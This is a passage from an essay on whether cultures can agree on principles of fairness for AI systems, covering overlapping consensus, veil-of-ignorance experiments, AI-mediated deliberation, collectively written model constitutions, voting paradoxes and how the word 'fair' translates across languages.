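The example also helps more with freedom than with equality. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reports that Taylor, who presented his paper at a workshop that year, advised caution where a culture does not readily accept a right such as gender equality. He warned that campaigners who presented the right as a radical break with the past could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. That may be good advice, but it means the union representative might have to wait a long time for a consensus on the part of fairness she cares about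 most.

### Sunstein on agreeing about cases

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorised. Judges on the same court often have conflicting theories of law, or no theory at all, and still have to decide who wins. They can do so by settling the case on narrow grounds and leaving the deeper questions open. Sunstein contrasted this with the agreements common in constitutions, where people accept an abstract idea such as equality but disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

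Rawls and Taylor look for shared principles, whereas Sunstein's judges may agree on little more than a verdict. The branches could do as the judges do by discussing real applicants and recording the decisions that everyone accepted. They would probably find more agreement this way than by debating what merit means, but they would still have to decide how to treat applicants unlike those they had discussed. If the company trained its system on the agreed decisions, the system would judge new applicants by whatever pattern it found in the data, and that pattern might not match a principle that any branch had accepted.

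### How the idea entered AI ethics

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to relations between East Asia and the West in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, which they wrote after a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust, compared with fundamental disagreements.

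One of their examples is privacy. Western observers tend to assume that China cares little about it, but in November 2019 the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for failing to protect personal data. Chinese observers often overlook how much American and European privacy rules differ. Another is China's social credit system, which Western media have often described as a single score for every citizen. Several scholars instead describe a patchwork of separate schemes, with some measures against fraud and local corruption.

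These examples show that the misunderstandings exist, but not how much of the mistrust comes from them, and neither concerns the fair distribution of jobs or money. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also accept that deep disagreements will remain, such as over the relationship between the individual, society and the state. They note that the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for AI that is "as fair as possible", much as Western documents do, but warn that countries may interpret the same principle differently or prioritize it differently.

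ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think some uses of AI don't need a global standard. In healthcare, cultures may weigh the trade-offs so differently that regional standards are necessary. International agreement matters more for military AI, because automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can exercise judgement. It also matters wherever people in one region use a system developed in another. The hiring system is one such case, but it also resembles healthcare, since branches may disagree about how to weigh loyalty against test scores. The branches could reasonably agree on a few prohibitions and each set their own weights, although this doesn't help when a single post is open to applicants from every country.

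ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as evidence that people can agree on practice without agreeing on values. Governments could not have agreed on the treaty if they had first needed to settle the fundamental questions of ethics. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it gives little reason to expect the most powerful developers of AI to accept limits on themselves.

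In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. Even if developers found that theory, many people would reject it, and the developers would be imposing it on them. Gabriel considered three possible sources of fair principles: an overlapping consensus on human rights, a choice behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance" (where people do not know their own position in society), and methods of combining people's views, such as voting. In his account, the process of choosing values for AI must be fair, and fairness may also be one of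 the values chosen.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the split between researchers who worked on the present harms of AI and those who worked on its long-term risks. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that both had reason to want, without trying to settle their larger disagreement. The proposal is sensible, but the two groups mostly shared a profession and its habits of argument, so its success would be weak evidence that people from different cultures could do the same.

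### Vague words

People who seem to agree on a principle may have agreed only on a word, and Taylor describes how hard it is to find even the right word. Jack Donnelly proposed "human dignity" as the value that all cultures share. The Japanese jurist Yasuaki Onuma replied that dignity belongs to the same Western philosophical tradition as rights, and proposed the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being instead. Taylor worried that "dignity" might be too precise and too closely tied to one culture, and "well-being" too vague.

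He concluded that people do not need a common name for their deepest values, because the consensus only has to cover norms of conduct. This works well for a specific norm, such as a ban on rejecting applicants because they are pregnant. It works less well for a norm like "treat applicants fairly", which is also about conduct but is at least as vague as "dignity".

In a related objection from 2009, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argued that if people with different justifications try to share norms, the norms may become so thin that they have no moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply, following Johnny Søraker, that a norm is more robust when several traditions each have their own serious reasons for it, since it can survive if one of those reasons fails. This reply is convincing where all the reasons support the norm, but not in a case like the traveller's, which only one of the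 reasons covers.

A vague agreement can still be useful. Once a branch has signed a promise of fairness, its employees have one more principle to hold it to, and Walzer expects critics to argue in this way.

### Unequal power

The branches may also sign because head office pays their salaries. Rawls would call that a modus vivendi, even if the wording were sincere. Governments can put similar pressure on their own citizens. At the 1996 workshop, the political scientist Donald Emmerson pointed out that Taylor's idea came from a liberal democratic setting and people in authoritarian states would be much less free to reach an unforced consensus. Other participants thought that excluding some groups would defeat the purpose of the discussion. A government's signature is therefore poor evidence of what its citizens would accept.

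Rawls replied that an agreement can improve with time. People who first accept toleration because they cannot win may come to support it for its own sake after living under it for a generation or two. This plausibly describes what happened in much of Europe. The possibility of such a change gives the branches a reason to sign an imperfect code now, but not to call it a consensus yet.

A consensus that everyone joins freely could still be unjust, as could a norm found in every culture. Connolly raises this objection, suggesting that the major world religions may once have agreed on practices that oppressed women. One reader of his post replied that such an agreement would not have been a consensus. That is true if the women were among the parties, but religious leaders have often spoken for them. Another reader thought the objection missed the point, because people seek a consensus when they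 cannot prove to each other that a norm is right but still need fair terms on which to cooperate. This seems correct, and it means that Nussbaum's critic of a unanimous society cannot rely on the third view for support.

### Disputes that no method can settle

Molotokienė (2026), in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general reason for doubt. She writes in the abstract that cultures do not agree on common ethical guidelines for AI, partly because there is no universally accepted and reliable way to resolve disagreements about values. She does not develop this argument in the article, and her conclusion is more hopeful. She recommends treating different practices as interpretations of the same universal norms, an idea from the philosopher Charles Ess, and using practical wisdom to apply the norms in each context.

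The premise about method is probably true, but it does not refute the third view. Maritain, Rawls and Taylor all proposed overlapping agreement because they assumed that people would never settle their deepest disagreements. The lack of a method causes more trouble later, when people apply the principles they have agreed on. For example, if every branch accepts both equalised odds and predictive parity, they will usually have to give up one, and their separate reasons could lead them to disagree about which.

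Rawls answered that people should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science when they apply their principles. This would help the branches settle whether people with a three-year gap do worse as engineers, but not how much worse a group would have to do before it was fair to count the gap against its members. Practical wisdom may help one manager decide that, but an equally wise manager in another country may decide differently.

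### How to tell a real consensus from a verbal one

The company could test whether its branches have really agreed. Before they adopt the rule about career gaps, each branch judges the same old applications without seeing the others' verdicts. These should include cases where the branches' reasons point to different verdicts, such as the applicant with small children, one who nursed a friend, and the one who travelled. After adopting the rule, the branches separately judge a new set with the same mix of cases. If the consensus is real, their verdicts will move closer together, and some branches will accept applicants they would previously have turned down. If it is only verbal, each branch will decide much as it did before and cite the rule in support.

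Head office should not see which branch gave which verdict, or the branches may give the answers it wants. Even then, the test would not show whether the agreement could survive a change in power. Someone would have to repeat it after one branch had grown large enough to ignore the others. The verdicts might also converge only for people who cared for a parent. The branches would then have a real agreement about those cases but would still need to decide what to do about other gaps.

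## The view that cultures should agree on a procedure

On the last of the four views, branches that cannot agree on which career gaps to excuse could agree on how to decide, and accept the result. Gabriel similarly argues for choosing values through a fair process. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on his argument to suggest that people who disagree about principles may still be happy with the results of such a process.

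People find it harder to accept losing a disagreement about fairness than losing a coin toss. Someone who thinks it wrong to mark the applicant down for looking after her parent will still think so after losing a vote. They may accept the result anyway, as people obey laws they voted against, but they need some reason to respect the procedure. Philosophers and AI developers have mostly considered three procedures: choice by people who don't know their own position in society, discussion among everyone affected, and voting.

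### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, race, sex, talents or moral beliefs, so they cannot choose principles that favour themselves. For example, someone choosing principles for hiring would not know whether they were the branch manager, the manager's nephew or an applicant with a three-year gap in their work history.

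Philosophers disagree about what such people would choose. Suppose four people have fields that yield 4, 12, 24 and 40 trees, and an AI assistant can harvest either 8 more trees on the poorest field or 20 more on the richest. Helping the poorest field raises the smallest harvest from 4 to 12 and the average to 22. Helping the richest leaves the smallest harvest at 4 but raises the average to 25. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst position, because it might be theirs. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would treat each position as equally likely and choose the higher average.

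Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this with a similar game in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people, and recruited residents of the United Kingdom for the main ones. Each participant joined a group of four, in which the other three were really computer programs, and expected a bonus for every tree harvested on their field. Participants chose whether to instruct the assistant to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the richest fields. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

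In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose priority for the worst off. In the two largest, with about 890 people each, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as among people who knew their field. In the fifth study, the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers there showed charts of the results but called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the veil may affect people's choices only when they see the principles described in words.

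The researchers also tested whether people would stand by their choice. They assigned everyone a new field and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. This gives some support to the hope that people will accept what a procedure produces. But among people who had chosen the largest total and would now lose by it, only about 30% kept to their choice, with or without the veil.

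Weidinger and colleagues think that the veil makes people consider fairness and that caution about risk plays a smaller part in their choices. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. I find this less convincing than the main result, because people explained their choice after making it, and anyone who has just helped the worst off is likely to call that fair. The veil also had an effect when participants knew that the other players were programs, to which they presumably owed nothing.

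The experiment hid much less than Rawls's veil does. Participants did not know their field, but they still had their upbringing and moral beliefs. Managers who don't know which applicant they will be still know what they think a daughter owes her mother. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, concedes that the veil on its own leads people to ignore too much of the real world, but defends it as a check on bias from our own concerns. The company can sensibly use it this way, as long as nobody expects it to remove disagreement about values.

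Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and neither was equal shares or reward by merit. Some earlier experiments found support for a mixture that combined a guaranteed minimum with some pursuit of a larger total. Weidinger and colleagues call for tests across cultures. They told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that earlier studies of the veil had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States. Their paper describes the results of such work as fairly stable across cultures, but those studies were not about AI.

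### Deliberation among the people affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that real people had to discuss norms with each other, whereas people behind Rawls's veil have no need to talk because they all reason from the same information. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that excludes nobody, lets everyone speak and raise objections, and is decided only by the better argument. The applicant would explain what she did during those three years instead of having to imagine being somebody else, and her colleagues would have to answer her.

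Real discussions are slow and small, and confident speakers tend to dominate them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system intended to help. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and put forward the drafts that did best. The members ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in private, and then ranked a set of revised statements.

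The experiments involved 5,734 people, all in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two summed up the group's opinions.

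Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion of groups unanimously supporting one side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in a comparison group of 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have done more than expose people to other views.

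Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Even so, people's views more often shifted towards the majority. The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

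This is good evidence that mediation can bring people within one country closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think the results depend on anything distinctive about Britain, but their participants shared a language and political institutions, which may well have helped. The researchers also point out that someone may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly.

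The participants also never spoke to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. In the company's case, this could matter as much as the statement's wording, because the applicant might want an answer from the manager who rejected her as well as a paragraph they could both sign.

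### When voting produces no winner

The Habermas Machine settled on its statements by election, so even this form of deliberation relied on voting. Voting has a problem of its own when there are more than two options. Suppose three equally large blocs have to choose a principle for dividing the benefits of an AI system, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
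|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Equal shares | Reward by merit | Priority to the worst off |
| Bloc 2 | Reward by merit | Priority to the worst off | Equal shares |
| Bloc 3 | Priority to the worst off | Equal shares | Reward by merit |

Each of these rankings is plausible. Bloc 1, for instance, might dislike any rule that requires officials to judge who is worst off. But blocs 1 and 3 prefer equal shares to merit, blocs 1 and 2 prefer merit to priority for the worst off, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer priority for the worst off to equal shares. Whichever principle the blocs adopt, two thirds of the voters would prefer a different one.

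If the blocs vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the principle. The cycle remains even if the blocs are unequal in size, as long as no bloc has half the votes.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. He considered every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and showed that none can meet all of these conditions:

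- It gives a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition, as the cycle shows. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second always produces totals that can be ranked, but it fails the third condition. Suppose the blocs have 40, 35 and 25 voters. Merit wins with 110 points, ahead of equal shares with 105 and priority for the worst off with 85. If someone withdraws the last-placed option, equal shares beats merit by 65 votes to 35, although nobody has changed their mind. Letting head office decide would meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth.

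Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, which doesn't apply when there are only two options, as in the experiment by Weidinger and colleagues. With three or more, a cycle is possible but not inevitable, and discussion may make one less likely. If bloc 1 came to see priority for the worst off as closer to equal shares than merit is, it would swap its second and third choices, and priority for the worst off would then beat both of the others. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there is always a majority winner, apart from ties, if the options can be placed along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own favourite. Deliberation could therefore help even when it doesn't produce agreement, by getting people to place the options along the same line.

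Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask how strongly people feel, since the theorem applies to voting rules that use only the order of people's preferences. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes a team that let people spread voting tokens over many statements. But this assumes that a token expresses the same strength of feeling for everyone, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The same update reports that many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, so a result might not stay valid for long.

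### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic's models judge their own answers against a list of training principles that the company calls a "constitution". In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write one. Huang and colleagues report that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicate, hateful and irrelevant rules, which left 275.

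They did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus", *s* is the statement and *g* runs over the groups. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement, it scores only 0.38, although about three quarters of all participants support it. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with roughly 85% support in each group.

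*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, since a group of reasonable size could block a statement, but the formula doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered for the software to detect. The formula would also become stricter if more groups took part. With ten groups, a statement would need about 97% support in each to reach the same cut-off. A world body that used the formula would have to lower the cut-off or accept a very short constitution.

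The public constitution includes principles favoring the "most fair and impartial" answer and respect for universal equality. It leaves out two statements because the groups did not agree on them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups agreed on the word "fair" and some general principles, but not on whether the individual or the collective should come first. People often describe that conflict as one between cultures, but all the participants lived in one country. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles, and acknowledge that this needs much more human input.

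The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. The trial showed that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public controlled the result, because the researchers chose the example statements and set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's document. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the process offers no formal guarantees, and proposes treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, a problem that voting theorists have studied in detail.

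### Trials with participants from many countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on fairness. They differed most over political and sexual content and over criticism of conspiracy theories.

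The participants agreed on which answers were better, not on a definition of fairness. Some of that agreement may also come from the ranking model, which OpenAI had earlier trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI's internal review then decided which of the proposed changes to adopt, without checking the final wording with the participants. The exercise was a consultation, since no one, including OpenAI, had agreed to be bound by the result. OpenAI itself says that no single default will satisfy everyone.

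The Collective Intelligence Project has gathered views more widely through its Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions through an AI system that also asks for their reasons. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its review of the same year, *Democracy and AI*, counts six rounds with over 10,000. According to a note from the organisation, one round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries. An average of about 14 people per country is enough for a rough picture of the world but not of any one country.

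The review describes widespread concern about fairness in every region, and strong preferences for transparency, explanation and a way to challenge decisions. It gives no figures for these patterns, and it also describes other preferences that differ by region and culture. The shared preferences are partly about procedure, which modestly supports the fourth view. The applicant could ask for an explanation and an appeal in any branch. But the participants were not choosing between principles of fairness, so the dialogues don't show that people would accept the result of such a choice.

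Larger samples suggest that the choice would be difficult. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries and found that what people wanted from language models varied substantially. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that each jurisdiction write its own constitution for AI, with public participation, and revise it as values change. This would avoid a worldwide vote in which majorities abroad could outvote a country, but majorities within the country could still outvote its minorities.

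### Who gets a vote, and how to count it

All three procedures treat the participants as equals. People behind the veil know only what they share as "free and equal moral persons", in the words of *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) presents their choice as one that citizens of a democracy might make. Habermas gives everyone the same right to speak. But the Confucian writers Yao and Qin, who would limit political participation to the able and virtuous, would have grounds to reject an equal vote. Defending the procedure as fair because everyone has an equal say would assume what they dispute.

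People who do accept equal votes must still decide who or what has one. Suppose five countries, with 90 million people in all, choose by first preference:

| | Population | Cultures | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 50 million | P | Reward by merit |
| Countries 2, 3 and 4 | 10 million each | Q, shared by all three | Equal shares |
| Country 5 | 10 million | R and S | Priority to the worst off |

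If each person has a vote, merit wins with 50 million votes. If each country has one, equal shares wins with three out of five. If each culture has one, priority for the worst off wins with two out of four. Someone also has to decide which groups count as separate cultures, and a group can gain votes by splitting. If countries 2, 3 and 4 persuaded the others that they were three separate cultures, equal shares would win the vote by culture too.

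Existing procedures differ in what they count. The United Nations General Assembly counts states, while the Habermas Machine counts people. Group-aware consensus gives equal weight to groups of unequal size, but it groups people by how they vote, not where they come from. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the United Nations add a "Citizens' Track" to its talks on AI. This would let the public be heard alongside governments, but it would not settle how much weight each should have.

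Defenders of an equal voice can point out that someone will choose the principles anyway. If the branches reject equal votes because equality is contested, head office will decide, and its claim to decide is at least as contested. I think this is the best reply, though it shows only that equal voting is no less justified than letting head office decide.

Supporters of this view can also present equal votes as a compromise. Someone who thinks the wise should rule may still accept one vote each when the parties can't agree on who is wise. This argument works better between countries than within them. A meritocrat may accept his own country's examinations as a way to rank its citizens, but two governments have no shared examination by which to rank each other.

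Another option is to count both people and countries. The Council of the European Union usually requires support from 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A rule like this protects both small countries and large populations, but it makes deadlock more likely. In the example, no principle wins both counts, so the existing arrangement would continue.

Cultures may agree more easily that people should be heard than that they should have equal power. Rawls's hierarchical society, the Islamic duty of *shura* and Confucius's advice to tell rulers the truth all let people be heard without requiring one vote per person. Each could support a rule that the company must hear the applicant before rejecting her, though someone would still have to make the decision.

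Few people would accept every possible result of a procedure, however fair the procedure was. Anthropic's partners removed hateful proposals before the vote, and OpenAI weighed public preferences against its safety policy. If the branches held a properly conducted vote and decided to exclude women, the union representative would still not think the shortlist fair. She would want the branches to rule out that result before voting, so they would first have to agree on at least one principle.

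## Whether the word "fair" can be translated

Before the branches could rule out a result, someone would have to write the rule in several languages. Leslie and colleagues note that "fairness" is notoriously difficult to translate. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), the Polish-born linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that fairness is an invention of modern English, and that other languages have no word for it unless they borrow the English one, as German has. If she is right, branches that work in different languages might fail to agree even on a word, which seemed the easiest of the five levels of agreement.

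### Fair teachers and just kings

Wierzbicka defines a word by restating its meaning in a small vocabulary, including "want", "know", "good" and "bad", that she believes every language has. Her definition of "that's not fair" comes to roughly this:

1. When people want to do something together, they know that they can act in some ways.
2. They also know that they can't act in certain other ways, because that would be bad for the others.
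3. They can count on nobody acting in those ways.
4. This person did, so the others can say "you can't do things like this".
5. Anyone else who hears about it will agree.

The definition requires people who have chosen to deal with each other, rules they all accept, and a harmful act that breaks the rules. It does not mention equal shares. A father can be strict but fair to an only child, even though there is no sibling to treat equally. If his rule is no television before homework, then to be fair he has to allow television once the homework is done.

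In Wierzbicka's view, English speakers call a king just and a teacher fair. A just king stands above his subjects and uses his power for their good, by punishing wrongdoers and compensating their victims. A teacher also has authority, but she and her students do something together, and they can be unfair to her too. Wierzbicka says rules are fair or unfair because people accept them in order to do something together, while laws are just or unjust because they bind people from above. These contrasts are tendencies at most, since English speakers often complain about unfair laws.

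Her most useful example is a market in Morocco or Indonesia where a vendor quotes different prices to different customers. She thinks it would be ridiculous to call his prices unfair, because he and his customers have not agreed to trade by fixed, public rules. Tourists do make this complaint, but she could answer that they are applying the rules of shops at home.

The same problem could arise in hiring. An applicant who calls her low score unfair implies that she and the company both accept a rule that the score breaks. In a branch where people expect to get jobs through friends and bargaining, there may be no such rule. She would then need a different complaint, such as that the system predicts badly.

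Wierzbicka also retells a story about Ann, an Aboriginal Australian woman with a sick child, who asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Janet refuses because everyone has to buy food in the morning, but she gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann thinks Janet has not been a good "sister" to her. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness, but one story is too little evidence for that. Ann may understand the rule and think that a sick child matters more.

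Wierzbicka gives the example of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who asked French-speaking children what was *pas juste*. They mentioned unequal slices of cake and cheating at games, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator translated *pas juste* as "not fair", although few English speakers would call breaking a plate unfair. English readers could easily mistake Piaget's research on a broader idea for research on fairness.

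### How old the idea is

In Old English, "fair" meant beautiful. Wierzbicka argues that it was still a rather general word of praise in the eighteenth century, when records from London's criminal court mention "a very fair answer" and a fair confession. People had spoken of fair play since the late sixteenth century, but its opposite was foul play, and the idea of rules came from the word "play". She suggests that "fair" gradually absorbed this idea, so that by the nineteenth century people could complain of unfair competition in business. She connects the change with John Locke's account of society as an agreement between free and equal people, and with a growing concern for correct procedure.

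The linguist Mark Liberman disputed the dates in January 2009, in the Language Log post *No word for fair?*. He found figurative uses of "fair play" about a century earlier than Wierzbicka's first examples. In a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, who died in about 1506, a sheep disguised as a dog chases a wolf. When the wolf discovers the trick, he asks whether the sheep calls this fair play. The wolf is protesting against a harm by appealing to a norm, which is much of what Wierzbicka's definition requires. But he also calls himself the sheep's master, so he may be objecting to insolence as much as to a broken rule.

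The Keywords Project reports that the *Middle English Dictionary* already gives "equitable, impartial, just" as a meaning of "fair". Wierzbicka generally answers such evidence by arguing that lexicographers read the modern meaning into old sentences. She may be right about some of them, but her own readings are open to the same doubt. Liberman asks for a quantitative way to track usage, which would let others check the argument.

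### Whether vocabulary changes behaviour

Economists took Wierzbicka's claim beyond linguistics. Bart Wilson, who studies how people divide money in experiments, wrote in The Atlantic in 2009 that "fair" has no one-to-one translation in any other language. His *Contra Private Fairness* (2012) argues that the rules of fair behaviour come from people's connections to their culture, not from private preferences. Vernon Smith's *The Fair and Impartial Spectator* (2016) uses Wierzbicka's work to interpret Adam Smith, and compares fairness to avoiding fouls in sport.

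The journalist James Surowiecki replied to Wilson that English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, yet nobody thinks this stops Americans from enjoying other people's failures. Wilson answered that people in different countries divide money differently in experiments. But he also reported that changing the experiment's set-up within the United States produced nearly as much variation, which a difference of language can hardly explain.

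Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language affects how people play such games, but he knew of careful experiments in which prompting bilingual people with one of their languages changed their performance on certain psychological tests by about half a standard deviation. The company could run a similar test by giving bilingual managers the same applications, with instructions in English for half the managers and in Polish for the rest. If the language made no difference to the shortlists, the missing Polish word would probably not explain disagreements between branches.

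Liberman also questioned whether a translation must match "fair" one-to-one. Wilson had discounted the German *gerecht* because it can also mean "just" or "equitable". But "fair" has several meanings too, including "considerable" and "slightly below average". Liberman asked whether English speakers therefore confuse fairness with "medium-sized portions of questionable quality". He still thought Wierzbicka's scholarship was serious and that Wilson had oversimplified it.

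### "Justice as fairness" in other languages

Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness", which is awkward to translate into a language that normally uses one word for both. The German version, *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*, keeps the English word. In Swedish, a child who thinks something is unfair says it is not *rättvist*, and the noun *rättvisa* also means justice.

David Ekstrand, a commenter on Liberman's post, described two Swedish translations of Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness". An early translation of one of Rawls's articles used "justice as clean play". Annika Persson, who translated *A Theory of Justice*, chose *skälighet* for "fairness", which means reasonableness, as in a reasonable price. Swedish once had a closer word, *billighet*, but *billig* now means "cheap". Another Swedish commenter insisted that *rättvis* means exactly the same as "fair". Liberman pointed out that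 Persson's phrase would then mean "fairness as reasonableness", which would miss Rawls's point.

On the website AskPhilosophers (2006), a reader whose language uses *justiça* for both justice and fairness asked how *justiça* could fail to be *justiça*. The philosopher Oliver Leaman replied that we judge whether a distribution is just by considering whether it is fair, which relies on the distinction the reader lacked. Rawls more helpfully explained that he meant the principles of justice are those people would choose in a fair situation, behind the veil of ignorance, not that justice and fairness are the same thing. A translator can say this in Swedish or Portuguese, even though the title "Justice as Fairness" is hard to translate.

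### Words in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili

English speakers use "fair" for both elections and prices. Common translations in other languages often use two different words.

| | A fair election | A fair price | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *gongzheng* (upright, impartial) | *gongping* (even-handed) | *pingdeng* |
| Arabic | *nazih* (honest, clean) | *adil* (just) | *musawah* |
| Hindi | *nishpaksh* (taking no side) | *uchit* (proper) | *samanta* |
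| Swahili | *haki* (justice, a right) | *haki* | *usawa* |

Arabic also has *insaf*, which dictionaries translate as fairness or equity and which shares a root with the word for "half". Hindi speakers borrowed the word through Persian and use it to mean justice. The Swahili words *haki* and *usawa* also come from Arabic. *Haki* also means a right, as in "human rights", so a Swahili speaker who demands a *haki* election is appealing to rights as well as fairness.

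Borrowing a word doesn't prove that the borrowers lacked the idea. Another commenter on Liberman's post said that Slovene has long had *pošten*, an almost exact match for "fair", but that children shout *to ni fer* because the borrowed word is shorter and sounds less stiff.

Chinese is a difficult case for Wierzbicka. *Gongping* combines the characters for "public" and "level", and dictionaries define it as handling matters reasonably without favouring one side. People use it to describe fair competition and to complain that something is not fair. The word is also old. A commenter on Liberman's post pointed to a chapter on *gongping* in the *Zhenguan zhengyao*, a Tang dynasty book on government. At the start of the chapter, the emperor's former attendants complain that other people received posts before them, and he replies that the only question is whether someone is fit for the job.

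By Wierzbicka's standard, the emperor is a just king because he stands above everyone involved. But the word for his impartiality is now also the ordinary word for a fair price or a fair game. Chinese speakers can therefore use one word for both justice and fairness, which she distinguishes.

### One AI principle in English and Chinese

UNESCO published its recommendation on the ethics of AI in several languages, so the English and Chinese wording can be compared. In English, the principle on fairness and non-discrimination calls for the "fairness" of AI systems, "equity" between rural and urban areas, a "fairer" world order, and a world in which every person is treated "equitably". The Chinese version, *人工智能伦理问题建议书* (2022), uses *gongping* for all four. Someone translating it back into English could not tell where the original had "fairness" and where it had "equity".

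This could matter to an applicant from a poor rural school. A company could argue from the English text that it owes her fairness, meaning a system that doesn't discriminate, and that equity between town and country is the government's responsibility. She could reply that the Chinese text uses one word for both. Her argument would be weak, because both versions say which duties belong to governments. The distinction is not firm in English either, since dictionaries often define "fair" and "equitable" in terms of each other, according to the Keywords Project.

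A second change comes from the word order. In the English version, those who develop and use AI should safeguard "fairness and non-discrimination of any kind", where "of any kind" presumably refers to discrimination. A literal translation of the Chinese is "all forms of fairness and non-discrimination". Read strictly, this would require a company to satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, which is usually impossible when base rates differ. Few readers would interpret it that way, but neither version gives companies a precise standard.

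The Chinese text keeps other distinctions, using *pingdeng* for the "equal" worth of every human being, *gongzheng* for "just" societies and *zhengyi* for "justice".

The last of these causes a problem in the other direction. China's 2019 principles for AI governance include one headed *gongping gongzheng*. The English text in China Daily and the version in DigiChina's *Translation* both call it "fairness and justice", although they translate the previous heading differently. *Gongzheng* is closer to impartiality, but a translator who followed UNESCO's usage would turn "justice" back into *zhengyi*, a grander word that Chinese speakers also use for a just cause or a just war.

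### Agreement without an equivalent word

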